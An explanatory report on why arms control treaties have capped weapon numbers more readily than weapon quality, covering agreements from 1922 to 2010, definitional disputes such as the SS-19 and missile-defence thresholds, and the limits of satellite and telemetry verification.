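# Why arms control has limited the number of weapons more readily than their quality

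## Limits on numbers, limits on quality, and the claim that numbers are easier

Arms control is cooperation between states, usually rivals, to restrain their own military forces. *An Introduction to Arms Control* (Larsen 2002) includes any agreement by which states regulate their military capability, including the location, number, readiness or type of their weapons. Such agreements have covered battleships, poison gas, land mines, missile defences and the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. In treaties about their main weapons, great powers have usually limited how many each side may hold but left each side largely free to improve them. The political scientist Samuel Huntington offered an early explanation of this pattern in his essay *Arms Races* (1958), published five years before Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear treaty.

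### What arms control is for

Until the late 1950s diplomats spoke mostly of disarmament, the reduction or abolition of weapons. American proposals in the first postwar decade failed. Larsen attributes this chiefly to the Soviet Union's rejection of the inspection that Western governments thought essential. Between 1958 and 1962 a group of strategists, most of them American, instead took the nuclear rivalry as given and asked which limited agreements would make it safer. Two of them, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gave arms control three aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961): to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less costly to prepare for.

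The aim of making war less likely rested on a particular idea of how a nuclear war might start, which Jervis sets out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. If whichever side strikes first can destroy most of the other side's weapons on the ground, even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack, because it may believe that it will otherwise be attacked. Its rival reasons in the same way, sees the preparations, and makes ready too. Schelling and Halperin called this first-strike advantage "the most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons". Some weapons are therefore more dangerous than others even in equal numbers. A missile on a submarine at sea is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so its owner has no reason to hurry, while a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos gives both sides a reason to hurry. For the same reason, arms control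 does not always mean disarmament. Larsen notes that states might sensibly agree to increase some kinds of weapon if the increase made war less likely.

The other two aims are simpler. If both sides hold fewer weapons, each spends less on building and maintaining them, and a war would do less damage. In practice, preventing war, and above all surprise attack, came to overshadow the other two aims.

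The same kind of agreement does not serve all three aims equally well. A ceiling on numbers serves economy and damage limitation fairly directly, since a state neither pays for nor fires a weapon it does not build. Whether a ceiling makes war less likely depends on which weapons remain under it and what they can do.

### Two kinds of limit

A quantitative limit caps how many weapons, launchers or warheads a state may have. In 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km) and for missiles carried by submarines. A qualitative limit restricts a weapon's characteristics, such as its size, range, explosive yield or type. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers agreed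 to build no battleship above 35,000 tons and to fit none with guns whose bore exceeded 16 inches.

The most extreme qualitative limit is a ban on a whole type of weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?* gives the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars states from producing or using weapons such as sarin or mustard gas. The same source also distinguishes horizontal agreements, which concern who may have a weapon at all. The main one is the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which deals more with the spread of weapons to new states than with rivalry between states that already have them.

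Limits on numbers and limits on quality sometimes overlap. A ban on a type of weapon is also a numerical limit of zero on that type. A cap on a fleet's total tonnage is a numerical limit, but it also affects design because naval staffs must choose between a few large ships and many small ones.

Arms races take the same two forms. Huntington defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A state can compete by adding to its forces or by replacing them with new and more effective ones, and the second kind of competition is a qualitative arms race. Scoville (1977) listed what the nuclear rivalry had produced in three decades: jets in place of piston-engined bombers, long-range missiles on land and in submarines, and thermonuclear explosives more than a thousand times as powerful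 as the Hiroshima bomb. Each of these changes could have happened without more weapons. When a state improves or replaces its weapons within the number a treaty permits, arms controllers call it modernization.

### The life of a weapon, and what outsiders can see of it

A new weapon passes through five stages, and a rival's view of it changes from one to the next.

In research, the first stage, scientists study materials, fuels, explosives or electronics, often with no particular weapon in mind and often with civilian uses in mind too. They work in laboratories, and a foreign government sees only published papers and whatever its spies can collect. In development, engineers turn the knowledge into a design and build prototypes, also mostly indoors.

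Testing is easier to observe. A long-range missile has to fly thousands of kilometres, radioing data on its performance (telemetry) to the ground. A nuclear explosion shakes the earth or releases radioactive debris. Rivals can record all of this from outside the testing state's territory with radars, ships, aircraft and seismometers. Production takes place indoors again, and although a satellite can photograph a factory, it cannot easily count what workers assemble inside. Deployment, when armed forces receive the weapon and put it where they can use it, is the most visible stage. Missile silos take a long time to dig, submarines return to port, and bombers stand on runways.

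Numerical limits on deployed weapons therefore apply at the stage outsiders can observe best. The features that make one weapon better than another are mostly determined during research and development, the stage outsiders can observe least, though tests briefly reveal them.

Huntington stressed that nothing stays secret for good. A weapon takes years to go from first design to use in quantity, and in that time knowledge of it leaks. One of his naval examples shows the delay before a rival finds out. In the autumn of 1860 France began ten ironclads, warships with iron armour, in addition to six already under way. The British government learned of the programme in February 1861 and answered with nine of its own.

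Counting was also difficult. In 1914, by the same account, the German general staff thought the French army had 121,000 more men than its own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. In 1909, Britain authorised four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected that Germany was building more than it had announced. In 1956, reports of Soviet aircraft production that later assessments found much too high helped persuade the US Congress to give the Air Force an additional $900 million.

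Counting weapons became dependable enough for treaties with the arrival of what diplomats call national technical means: a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used to check a treaty without entering the other state's territory. For the first decade or so of the nuclear age, the United States had insisted on proven, intrusive inspection before it would accept any limits, and negotiations had deadlocked. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, describes how the circle around Schelling and Halperin, which she calls the Cambridge community, proposed a lower standard. They considered national technical means "adequate" if they could deter militarily significant violations, or detect them in time to prevent damage to national security. On that standard, a handful of concealed missiles hardly matters to a state with a thousand, and a violation large enough to matter would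 probably be detected. In both of their 1972 agreements, the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. On-site inspection inside the Soviet Union became part of a missile treaty only in 1987, and according to an article in The New York Review of Books, it took a political decision at the highest level.

### Huntington's explanation

Huntington surveyed thirteen arms races, from the Anglo-French naval rivalry that began in 1840 to the Soviet-American nuclear one. He counted a disarmament agreement as successful if it stayed in force for at least five years, and he observed that successful agreements generally set quantitative limits. He gave two reasons for this.

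One explanation is that the rivals are quarrelling about their relative strength. Huntington argues that an arms race begins when two states want different ratios of strength between them, and that the ratios they want stay much the same when the weapons change. For nearly a century before 1841, the French navy had about two-thirds as many seamen as the British. That year France raised its number almost to the British level. Over the next quarter of a century the two navies went from sail to steam and from wood to iron, then settled back at three to two in Britain's favour. A treaty that fixes a ratio therefore settles the point in dispute, which a ban on a kind of engine or gun would leave open.

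The other reason is that the number of ships or missiles is, in his words, "much more subject to the control of governments" than the course of science. A cabinet that wants fewer battleships can stop ordering them, but it cannot decide what physicists will find out, least of all in another country. Earlier in the essay he argued that separate groups of scientists working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time, and he noted that the Soviet hydrogen explosion came only ten months after the American one. He also thought that "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary," so he did not expect governments to hold back once they could build a weapon.

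Huntington thought numbers were easier to limit than quality, but he did not think that agreements on numbers came easily. Between 1912 and 1914 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, repeatedly proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a time. The Germans saw this as an attempt to halt the race while Britain was ahead. Huntington thought limits had a chance when they formed part of a wider political settlement, when they covered a narrow range of weapons, and when those weapons no longer seemed decisive. By 1922 many Americans believed that the battleship had passed its peak. In 1935 Britain and Germany could agree on the relative size of their fleets, which they had failed to do before 1914, because both now cared more about aircraft. His other examples of success were the Rush-Bagot agreement on the Great Lakes, the Chilean-Argentine pact of 1902 and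 the London treaty of 1930. All the successes he named concern warships, which are large, slow to build and hard to hide. He did not discuss whether numbers would also be easier to limit for smaller weapons.

Huntington also wrote that a quantitative agreement tends to channel competition into quality, while an agreement against innovation tends to channel it into quantity. This report uses "channelling" to mean the shift of rivalry from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. As a hypothetical example, Huntington suggested that if the two superpowers banned the building and testing of ICBMs, they might respond with a race in the number of aircraft and bases.

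The second claim follows from the first and his view that races in quality are less likely than races in numbers to end in war, since they burden the population less and tend to keep the rivals evenly matched. If he is right, a cap on numbers makes war less likely by pushing the rivals towards the safer race, and a ban on new weapons makes war more likely. He thought a cap on numbers was both feasible and desirable for the superpowers of 1958. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors warned that many members would question his favourable view of qualitative races.

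### What the theorists of 1961 wanted to control

Gallagher writes that Schelling and Halperin, founders of arms-control theory, thought the risk of nuclear war depended more on the technical characteristics of the two forces than on the size of the stockpiles. They recommended cooperation to protect each side's ability to retaliate and to keep its command and communications reliable. They advised against very large forces designed for a rapid strike at the other side's weapons, satellites and leaders. Larsen writes that early theorists in general saw restraining certain technologies as practically the same as reducing the risk of war. The obvious candidates for limitation were the systems that most helped a surprise attack on retaliatory forces, or that weakened either side's ability to threaten retaliation.

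Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year. Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, quotes his definition of arms control as international restraint on armaments policy in respect of "the level of armaments, their character, deployment or use". The definition thus included quality as well as numbers from the start. Bull also wrote that arms races need not lead to war but can take directions that undermine security against it, so some improvements in weapons may be harmless and others not.

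Huntington would have let quality improve and capped the numbers, whereas Schelling and Halperin cared most about which qualities the weapons had. Their selective approach would be harder to negotiate than a halt to all improvement, because the two sides must agree on which improvements are dangerous. Nobody in this group expected technology to stand still by itself. Introducing a collection of essays by many of them, Wiesner (1960) wrote in *Arms Control* that neither superpower would lag for long in developing any new weapon, and that each was in effect running an arms race with itself.

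Bull had already noticed a condition under which governments might accept a restraint on technology. *The Arms Race and the Banning of Nuclear Tests* (O'Neill and Schwartz, 1987) reprints a 1959 article in which he asked why the great powers had come so close to a test ban. He attributed this partly to public alarm about the medical effects of the tests and partly to the wish for some token agreement after wider talks had collapsed. He also pointed out that both sides had just completed successful test series and would soon gain less militarily from further tests.

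### Agreements from 1922 to 2010

The years below are years of signature. The last column lists the main things the parties left open. MIRVs are several warheads on one missile, each of which can be aimed at a separate target. Throw-weight is the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry to its target.

| Agreement | Cap on numbers | Limit on quality | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
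| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Size and guns of each ship | Number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | None | No use of poison gas or germ weapons in war | Making and storing them |
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | Tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Size and guns of several ship types | Aircraft; speed and armour |
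| Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935 | German fleet as a share of the British | None of its own | Ship design; aircraft |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | None | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Underground tests; all numbers |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Land- and submarine-based missile launchers | No converting of light-missile silos for heavy missiles | MIRVs, accuracy, bombers |
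| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Sites and interceptor launchers | No sea-, air-, space-based or mobile land-based systems | Research; better interceptors at permitted sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Zero | Whole type banned | Defensive and peaceful research |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Zero | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
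| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Throw-weight | Accuracy; most new types |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Almost none | Modernization |

Four rows do not fit the claim that agreements fix numbers. The Geneva Protocol and the Partial Test Ban Treaty set no ceiling, and the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty each abolished a type of weapon. Counting zero as a number would make the last two fit, but the claim would then cover every ban and explain nothing about quality. All four passed Huntington's test of five years in force, though survival is a weak measure of success. The Soviet Union kept biological weapons after joining the convention, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and the states that used gas in the First World War violated earlier bans agreed at The Hague.

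Four more rows fit only partly. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped tonnage and also restricted the size and guns of individual ships. The ABM Treaty set strict numerical limits, but the parties also agreed not to develop or test whole families of missile defence, which is as clear a limit on technology as any in the table. START I mostly limited numbers but also capped throw-weight.

SALT I, New START and the Anglo-German agreement of 1935 closely match Huntington's description. He wrote "generally", so a few exceptions do not refute him. The list of eleven prominent agreements is also not a fair sample of all those that states have tried to reach, because it leaves out failures such as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1936. *Arms Control and Arms Race* reports that delegates there tried to ban "offensive" weapons but could not agree on which weapons those were.

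## Why performance is hard to define in a treaty

To cap the number of weapons, rival governments must agree on which objects to count. Capping quality takes more agreement, because they must choose a characteristic to measure, set the value at which a weapon becomes forbidden, and decide how to treat weapons that fall close to that value or that nobody foresaw when drafting the treaty.

Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, is a very simple arms limit. It barred each superpower from starting construction of additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and it set no numerical ceiling. The negotiators still had to define an ICBM. A missile qualified if its range exceeded the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, which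 diplomats later put at 5,500 km. The agreement treated all missiles above that threshold alike, whether they could fly 6,000 km or 12,000 km. The definition caused no trouble in 1972 because neither side had a land-based missile with a range close to the threshold.

The word "fixed" caused trouble. The American delegation had wanted to ban mobile land-based launchers as well, but it withdrew the proposal to get the agreement signed. It then announced unilaterally that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

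Limits on numbers need definitions too, because every count rests on a category, and the category reflects a judgement about what its members can do. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that anyone could draw a clean line between limits on numbers and limits on performance. But a limit on performance demands more of its definition. The definition in a freeze on silos mostly covers objects that already exist, whereas the definition in a performance limit has to cover weapons that engineers have not yet designed, and the engineers will know the definition when they design them.

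### "Offensive" weapons at Geneva

Before the World Disarmament Conference opened in 1932, a League of Nations commission spent years looking for a common measure of military strength. According to Gessert and Cover, the commission hoped to find formulas that would equate the effectiveness of different weapons and forces, so that every state could cut by the same percentage without changing the ratios of power between them. The commission produced voluminous studies but reached no agreement.

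The conference turned to a simpler idea, which Britain in particular favoured, of banning offensive weapons but not defensive ones. If states kept only weapons suited to defence, no attack could succeed and everyone would be secure. In April 1932 the conference endorsed the principle and asked its land, naval and air commissions to name the most specifically offensive weapons.

Each state's answer reflected its arsenal and situation. Britain and the United States, which had the largest battle fleets, considered the battleship defensive and the submarine offensive, while several weaker naval powers argued the reverse. Britain wanted to ban heavy tanks but keep the lighter ones its small army relied on. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from owning tanks, submarines or military aircraft, argued that the victors of 1918 had already identified the offensive weapons when they disarmed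 Germany. In 1933 a British draft convention would have banned aerial bombing except for "police purposes" in outlying regions, where the Royal Air Force used bombers against rebellious tribes.

The delegates were plainly self-interested, but they could also defend most of the classifications with a respectable military argument. A battleship can protect merchant ships or blockade ports. A tank is equally useful for breaking through a line of trenches and for recapturing a line the enemy has broken. Whether a weapon is offensive depends on how forces use it, so the delegates had no physical property to measure. Gessert and Cover blame the failure partly on political infighting and partly on delegates who paid too much attention to the weapons and too little to the operations in which armies might use them. Hitler took power in January 1933, German demands for equality in arms mounted, and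 the talks collapsed in May 1934.

After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, in which guided missiles destroyed many tanks and aircraft, some American analysts described precision-guided weapons as defensive because tanks and aircraft lead an attack. In *The Future of Conventional Arms Control* (1975), the RAND analyst Foster thought such claims tended to assume that only one side had the new weapons and to judge each weapon in a narrow, contrived battle. If both armies had them, the smaller army might end up worse off than before.

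### The missile that only Washington called heavy

Forty years after Geneva, American and Soviet negotiators attempted a more modest limit on quality. In Article II of the *Interim Agreement*, each side promised not to convert launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for heavy ICBMs. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing small missiles with ones like the SS-9, the largest in the Soviet arsenal. A bigger missile can carry more or larger warheads, and American planners feared an attack on their silos. Engineers can measure size, unlike offensiveness, but the agreement does not define "light" or "heavy".

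On 26 May 1972, the day the two countries signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, the American delegation said it regretted that the Soviet side had not been willing to agree on a definition of a heavy ICBM. It announced that the United States would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service in either country, in effect the Soviet SS-11. The statement did not specify how much greater the volume had to be, and it did not bind the Soviet Union, whose delegates had refused to accept it.

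The delegations did agree that modernization would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of a silo, and the two chief negotiators, Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, confirmed that this meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The limit was a range rather than a single figure, and the rule did not specify which dimensions could grow. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Increasing only the diameter by 15 per cent would increase the volume by about 32 per cent (1.15²), and increasing both diameter and depth by 15 per cent would increase it by about 52 per cent (1.15³).

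Silo size was also a poor guide to missile size. Designers normally leave space around a missile so that hot exhaust can escape. If compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine lights, a larger missile can fill much of that space. Soviet engineers built the SS-17, one of two replacements for the SS-11, to launch this way.

The other replacement was the SS-19, which Soviet forces began deploying in converted SS-11 silos in the mid-1970s. It had roughly three times the throw-weight of the SS-11 and could carry up to six separately aimed warheads. It was a heavy missile by the American definition. In 1975 the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two governments had created to settle questions about their agreements. The Soviet side replied that it had never accepted the American definition, and American officials concluded that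 they could not call the deployment a violation. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article critical of Soviet conduct, calls the deployment "an obvious circumvention" of Article II. That is one side's judgement, but "circumvention" is apt because the Soviet Union had defeated the purpose of a rule without breaking its text.

In November 1975 the definition of a heavy missile was still on the American list of unresolved issues for the next agreement. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that the US Senate never approved, settled the definition by replacing volume with launch-weight and throw-weight. A missile was heavy if it exceeded, on either measure, the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed when they signed, which was the SS-19. The treaty also replaced the old rule on silo dimensions with a 32 per cent cap on the growth of a silo's internal volume, which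 is the growth that a 15 per cent increase in diameter alone would give.

Better drafting in 1972 might not have helped. The SS-19 was already in development, and Soviet negotiators knew what the Americans meant by "heavy". They refused to define the word because the obvious definition would have ruled out the missile. Vague wording allowed both governments to sign, and by 1979 they could agree on a precise threshold because it no longer ruled out anything the Soviet Union wanted.

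### Missile defence and the 1997 line

The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, posed a harder problem of definition. It allowed each side only a small number of interceptors against long-range missiles. Both countries also had air defences against aircraft, and the Soviet Union had thousands of launchers for them. If engineers could upgrade those launchers to shoot down strategic missiles, the cap on interceptors would mean little, so the treaty also had to limit the performance of air defences.

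In Article VI of the ABM Treaty, each party promised not to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty set no range or speed at which a missile became "strategic", and it did not define a test in an ABM mode. The United States again issued its own interpretation, with examples. An interceptor would count as tested in an ABM mode if it flew against a target whose path resembled that of a strategic missile, and so would a radar that took measurements of such a target as it re-entered the atmosphere.

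In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence observed what looked like a radar of the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system tracking strategic missiles during tests. When the United States complained in the commission, the Soviet Union denied any breach, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. The commission agreed on a fuller definition of testing in an ABM mode in 1978.

That definition dealt with anti-aircraft systems, which most governments could tell apart from missile defences. The distinction blurred when countries began to build defences against shorter-range missiles, such as the Scuds that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. The ABM Treaty did not restrict these defences as such. Yet a missile's speed increases smoothly with its range. A missile flying 300 km reaches about 1.7 km per second, one flying 3,500 km reaches about 5, and an ICBM flying 10,000 km reaches about 7. There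 is no physical threshold at which a missile becomes strategic, so a defence that works against the fastest shorter-range missiles might also have some ability against long-range ones.

From 1993, American and Russian negotiators tried to agree on which missile defences to permit. The United States wanted to permit any system that had not been tested against a target faster than 5 km per second. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptor, because a faster interceptor can defend a wider area and reach more kinds of target. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements that combined these approaches.

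| System | Limit on targets in tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Speed of 5 km per second; range of 3,500 km | Permitted if the tests stay within the limits |
| Interceptors above 3 km per second | The same | Tests beyond the limits banned; no agreed ruling on the systems themselves |
| Space-based interceptors for such defences | None needed | Banned |

These statements supplied the units and thresholds that Article VI lacked, and a rule for the cases in between, but they were still open to objection. Some submarine-launched missiles that the superpowers had counted as strategic in 1972 flew less than 3,500 km. A system may also be able to do more than its tests have shown. For interceptors faster than 3 km per second, the parties left each government to decide whether its own systems complied, so the dispute over those systems continued.

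As in SALT II, diplomats set the threshold, here 3 km per second, just above the performance of a weapon that one side was determined to keep. The interceptor for the Theater High Altitude Area Defense, the main American land-based programme of the time, had a speed a little under 3 km per second. President Clinton never submitted the agreed statements to the Senate. Russia's parliament approved them in 2000, but they never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

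### Many qualities, lines and new machines

Better drafting could have reduced the faults common to the SS-19 and missile-defence cases but not removed them, because a weapon has many qualities and a treaty can usually specify only a few. A missile's value depends on its range, payload, accuracy, number of warheads and resistance to attack. A limit on volume restrains payload only roughly, because better fuel or a lighter structure lets a missile of the same size carry more. A limit on throw-weight does not restrict accuracy. Gessert and Cover drew a general lesson from the League's failure with formulas, that calculations of relative effectiveness invite long arguments, which governments can use for political ends. Where weapons share one obvious unit, such as kilotons of explosive yield, negotiators at least agree on what to measure.

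Any threshold also leaves room for designs just below it. The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile first deployed in the 1970s, had a range of about 5,000 km, a little short of the 5,500 km that made a missile intercontinental. It used two stages of the SS-16, an ICBM. The SS-20 was meant for targets in Europe and Asia, so its designers may not have chosen the range to escape SALT, but it still lay outside the SALT ceilings. Range limits worked better when the parties banned all ground-launched missiles within a wide band of ranges, as they did in 1987.

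Negotiators had more success with a list and a procedure than with a numerical limit on performance. *SALT II* (1979) defined heavy bombers partly by naming existing types and partly by comparison. A future type would count if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior to" the listed ones. The parties would notify each other of additions, case by case, in the Standing Consultative Commission. This rule could cover aircraft that did not exist yet, but the parties could still dispute what counted as "similar". They could not settle the status of the Soviet Backfire, a bomber that might reach the United States under some conditions. They left it off the list, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave separate assurances that he would not increase its range or production rate.

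The commission was set up to handle such cases, and its charter covered "situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as open questions of compliance. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, testified that it had worked rather well, and he gave much of the credit to a confidentiality rule that let the two sides speak candidly. The commission could adjust definitions as weapons changed, but it could not make either government give up a weapon. The *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), which American officials prepared for the commission's session that October, lists three matters concerning what a weapon could do among those awaiting a decision on whether to pursue them: the throw-weight of a submarine missile, the Backfire, and the rapid reloading of ABM launchers.

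New technology created a different difficulty, because a machine might do a forbidden job without fitting the old description. The ABM Treaty defined a missile defence by its purpose and then listed what it "currently" consisted of: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In the 1980s President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative raised the prospect of lasers and other devices in space, which led to a dispute over the word "currently". Negotiators had included it to cover inventions they could not foresee. On the traditional reading, it made the list only an illustration, so the ban on developing and testing space-based defences covered lasers as well. The Reagan administration proposed a "broad interpretation" that exempted devices based on new physical principles from that ban. The text gave better support to the traditional reading. The reference entry *SALT Treaties* calls the broad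 interpretation an ill-conceived attempt at unilateral reinterpretation, and a later administration repudiated it.

### Two studies for the arms control agency

In July 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency received two studies of whether governments could limit the quality of conventional weapons, meaning those other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Both had the main title *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*. Gessert and Cover wrote one at the General Research Corporation, and Dudzinsky and Digby (1976) wrote the other at RAND.

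Gessert and Cover classified improvements by their effect on the military balance. Some threatened to give one side a decisive advantage. Others upset part of the balance without overturning it, and obliged a rival to match or counter them. Most ordinary product improvements called for no major answer. Gessert and Cover stressed that these distinctions depended on the existing balance, not the technology itself. The same anti-tank missile might be a routine replacement in one region and alarming in another, so a treaty drafter could not judge its importance from its specifications.

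They then proposed four tests that any limit had to pass. The thing to be controlled must be distinctive enough that no uncontrolled weapon can do the same job as effectively. Governments must be able to control it and answer for it. An outsider must be able to discover violations reliably and in time. The other parties must have some recourse when they discover one. "Offensive" weapons most clearly failed the first test, distinctiveness.

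They applied these ideas to the stages at which governments might intervene.

| What governments would control | Judgement of Gessert and Cover | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | Among the least feasible | States report budgets differently and can hide spending; a cut does not determine which weapons improve |
| Research | Among the least feasible | Very hard to check; opponents fear falling behind |
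| Tests | Feasible for major weapons | Outsiders can detect large missile tests, but not trials of small arms |
| Production | Sometimes feasible | Easier to check than research, though a complete ban is difficult |
| Procurement and deployment | Mixed | States will not leave finished weapons in store, but may limit where they deploy them |
| Use in war | Feasible for weapons like gas | Long-standing revulsion, and other weapons can do the same job |
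| Sales and gifts to other states | Technically the most feasible | The obstacles are political |

They judged that attempts to limit the quality of conventional weapons had been mostly futile, except in a few cases where states broadly agreed that a development was especially destructive or destabilizing. They still thought that selected limits could be both desirable and feasible, and suggested four for further study. Only one, a ban on high-technology states producing advanced vehicle armour, dealt directly with a new technology. The others covered arms supplies to the Middle East, purchases of sophisticated weapons in Latin America, and American and Soviet naval forces in the Indian Ocean.

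Under the strictest limit Dudzinsky and Digby described, governments would define a performance category and ban the development, testing, production and deployment of any weapon that fitted it. They thought that limits combining quality with numbers might be more acceptable to the United States. A combined limit still needs a definition, but borderline cases matter less because a state that loses a dispute over one has to count the weapon instead of scrapping it.

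They also recommended that governments consider limits, in the short and medium term, on large, traditional weapons built to penetrate enemy defences. These weapons were becoming more expensive and more vulnerable to precision weapons. In the long term, they thought, governments would have to control the small, efficient modern weapons too. The year before, Foster had listed reasons why those weapons would be hard to regulate. Many were small and cheap, and ordinary factories could make them. A state could also disguise even the largest as an older weapon or as something civilian. He gave the example of a commercial Boeing 747 carrying remotely piloted aircraft, which would make it hard to identify the threat even after an attack had begun.

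## Why improvements are harder to verify than numbers

After agreeing on a definition, each side needs a way to check that the other keeps to it. In 1972 the superpowers settled for what each could observe from outside the other's territory. Their satellites were good for counting large weapons but showed little about how well those weapons would work.

### What satellites could settle

Silos do not move, so a satellite that misses one on a cloudy day can photograph it a week later. Analysts can count a submarine's launch tubes while it is in harbour. The 1972 agreements helped by banning "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification, though they exempted existing construction practices. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, concluded that national technical means could generally confirm that a state was keeping to numerical limits on specified weapons, and could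 detect at least some significant changes in quality.

Perry was less confident about judging the performance of the weapons that satellites photographed. A missile's accuracy depends on its guidance instruments and software, and better ones fit inside the same missile. Perry also thought that national technical means could not distinguish a missile with several warheads from a similar one with a single warhead.

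| Possible limit | Could outsiders check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed launchers | Yes | Silos are large and stay in place |
| Size of missiles | Partly | Dimensions are visible, but say little about accuracy or warheads |
| Number of ballistic missile tests | Yes | Test flights are conspicuous |
| Mobile ICBMs | A ban perhaps; a cap probably not | They can travel on ordinary roads and railways |
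| Range of cruise missiles | No | A slightly longer body can hold much more fuel |
| Range of bombers | No | Tanker aircraft can refuel them in flight |
| Research and development | Not without repeated close inspection | Most of it happens indoors |

Some limits on numbers are also hard to verify, such as a cap on mobile missiles, which are small and move. An analyst who finds one launcher does not know whether it is the tenth or the hundredth. A ban is easier to check because one sighting proves a violation.

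Negotiators sometimes agreed on a visible sign of a hidden quality. American newspapers reported in 1975 that the Soviet Union had agreed to display special warhead-handling equipment beside silos that held missiles with MIRVs, so that satellites could see it. SALT II had a more general rule that counted every launcher of a type tested with MIRVs as a MIRV launcher, whatever its missile carried. The rule worked because outsiders could observe the tests. Nobody found a comparable rule for guidance instruments or laboratory work.

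Methods of checking also go out of date. Perry pointed out that those adopted in 1972 were based on experience from the late 1960s with weapons of the mid-1960s. Finkelstein had warned in *Arms inspection* (1962) that an inspection system adequate at the start was unlikely to remain so, because ways of hiding improve along with ways of detecting, and new technology can overtake the weapons an agreement covers. A state that improves its weapons may therefore make them harder for its rival to check, even unintentionally.

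### What a flight test gives away

The telemetry a rival can record during a missile test typically includes acceleration, fuel flow, engine pressure and the time each stage separates.

Acceleration and fuel use are enough to estimate throw-weight. Suppose that the engine of a missile's last stage pushes with constant force. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the stage accelerates harder as it burns fuel and becomes lighter. If *a₁* and *a₂* are two readings of acceleration, Δ*m* is the fuel burned between them and *m* is the mass left at the second reading, then

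(*m* + Δ*m*) × *a₁* = *m* × *a₂*, which gives *m* = Δ*m* × *a₁* / (*a₂* − *a₁*).

In an invented example, a missile's acceleration rises from 4 to 8 times that of gravity while the stage burns 6 tonnes of fuel. The mass left after the burn is 6 × 4 / (8 − 4), or 6 tonnes. If the empty stage weighs 2 tonnes, the throw-weight is about 4 tonnes.

Accuracy is harder to work out. Circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land, depends on how far warheads land from their aim point. An observer can see where a test warhead lands but may not know where it was aimed. The scatter of several tests gives a hint, but an observer cannot use it to detect an error that pushes every warhead the same way. Perry warned that a carefully arranged series of tests might also hide a missile's range, throw-weight and ability to carry MIRVs.

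Under an agreed understanding in SALT II, each side could transmit telemetry from its tests however it liked, including in code, but could not engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when this impeded verification of the treaty. The understanding did not list the measurements that verification required, so a government that objected to a particular coded signal would have to reveal something about what it could intercept and how it used the signal. Perry made the more general point that, to stop a violation, a government may have to disclose that it knows of it, and so compromise the method that detected it. START I replaced this loose rule with a ban on encryption, with limited exceptions, and an exchange of recordings, which gave the treaty's limits on throw-weight a firmer basis.

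### The 150-kiloton limit

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield seems an ideal quality to limit because it has one agreed unit and seismic stations around the world can detect an explosion of that size.

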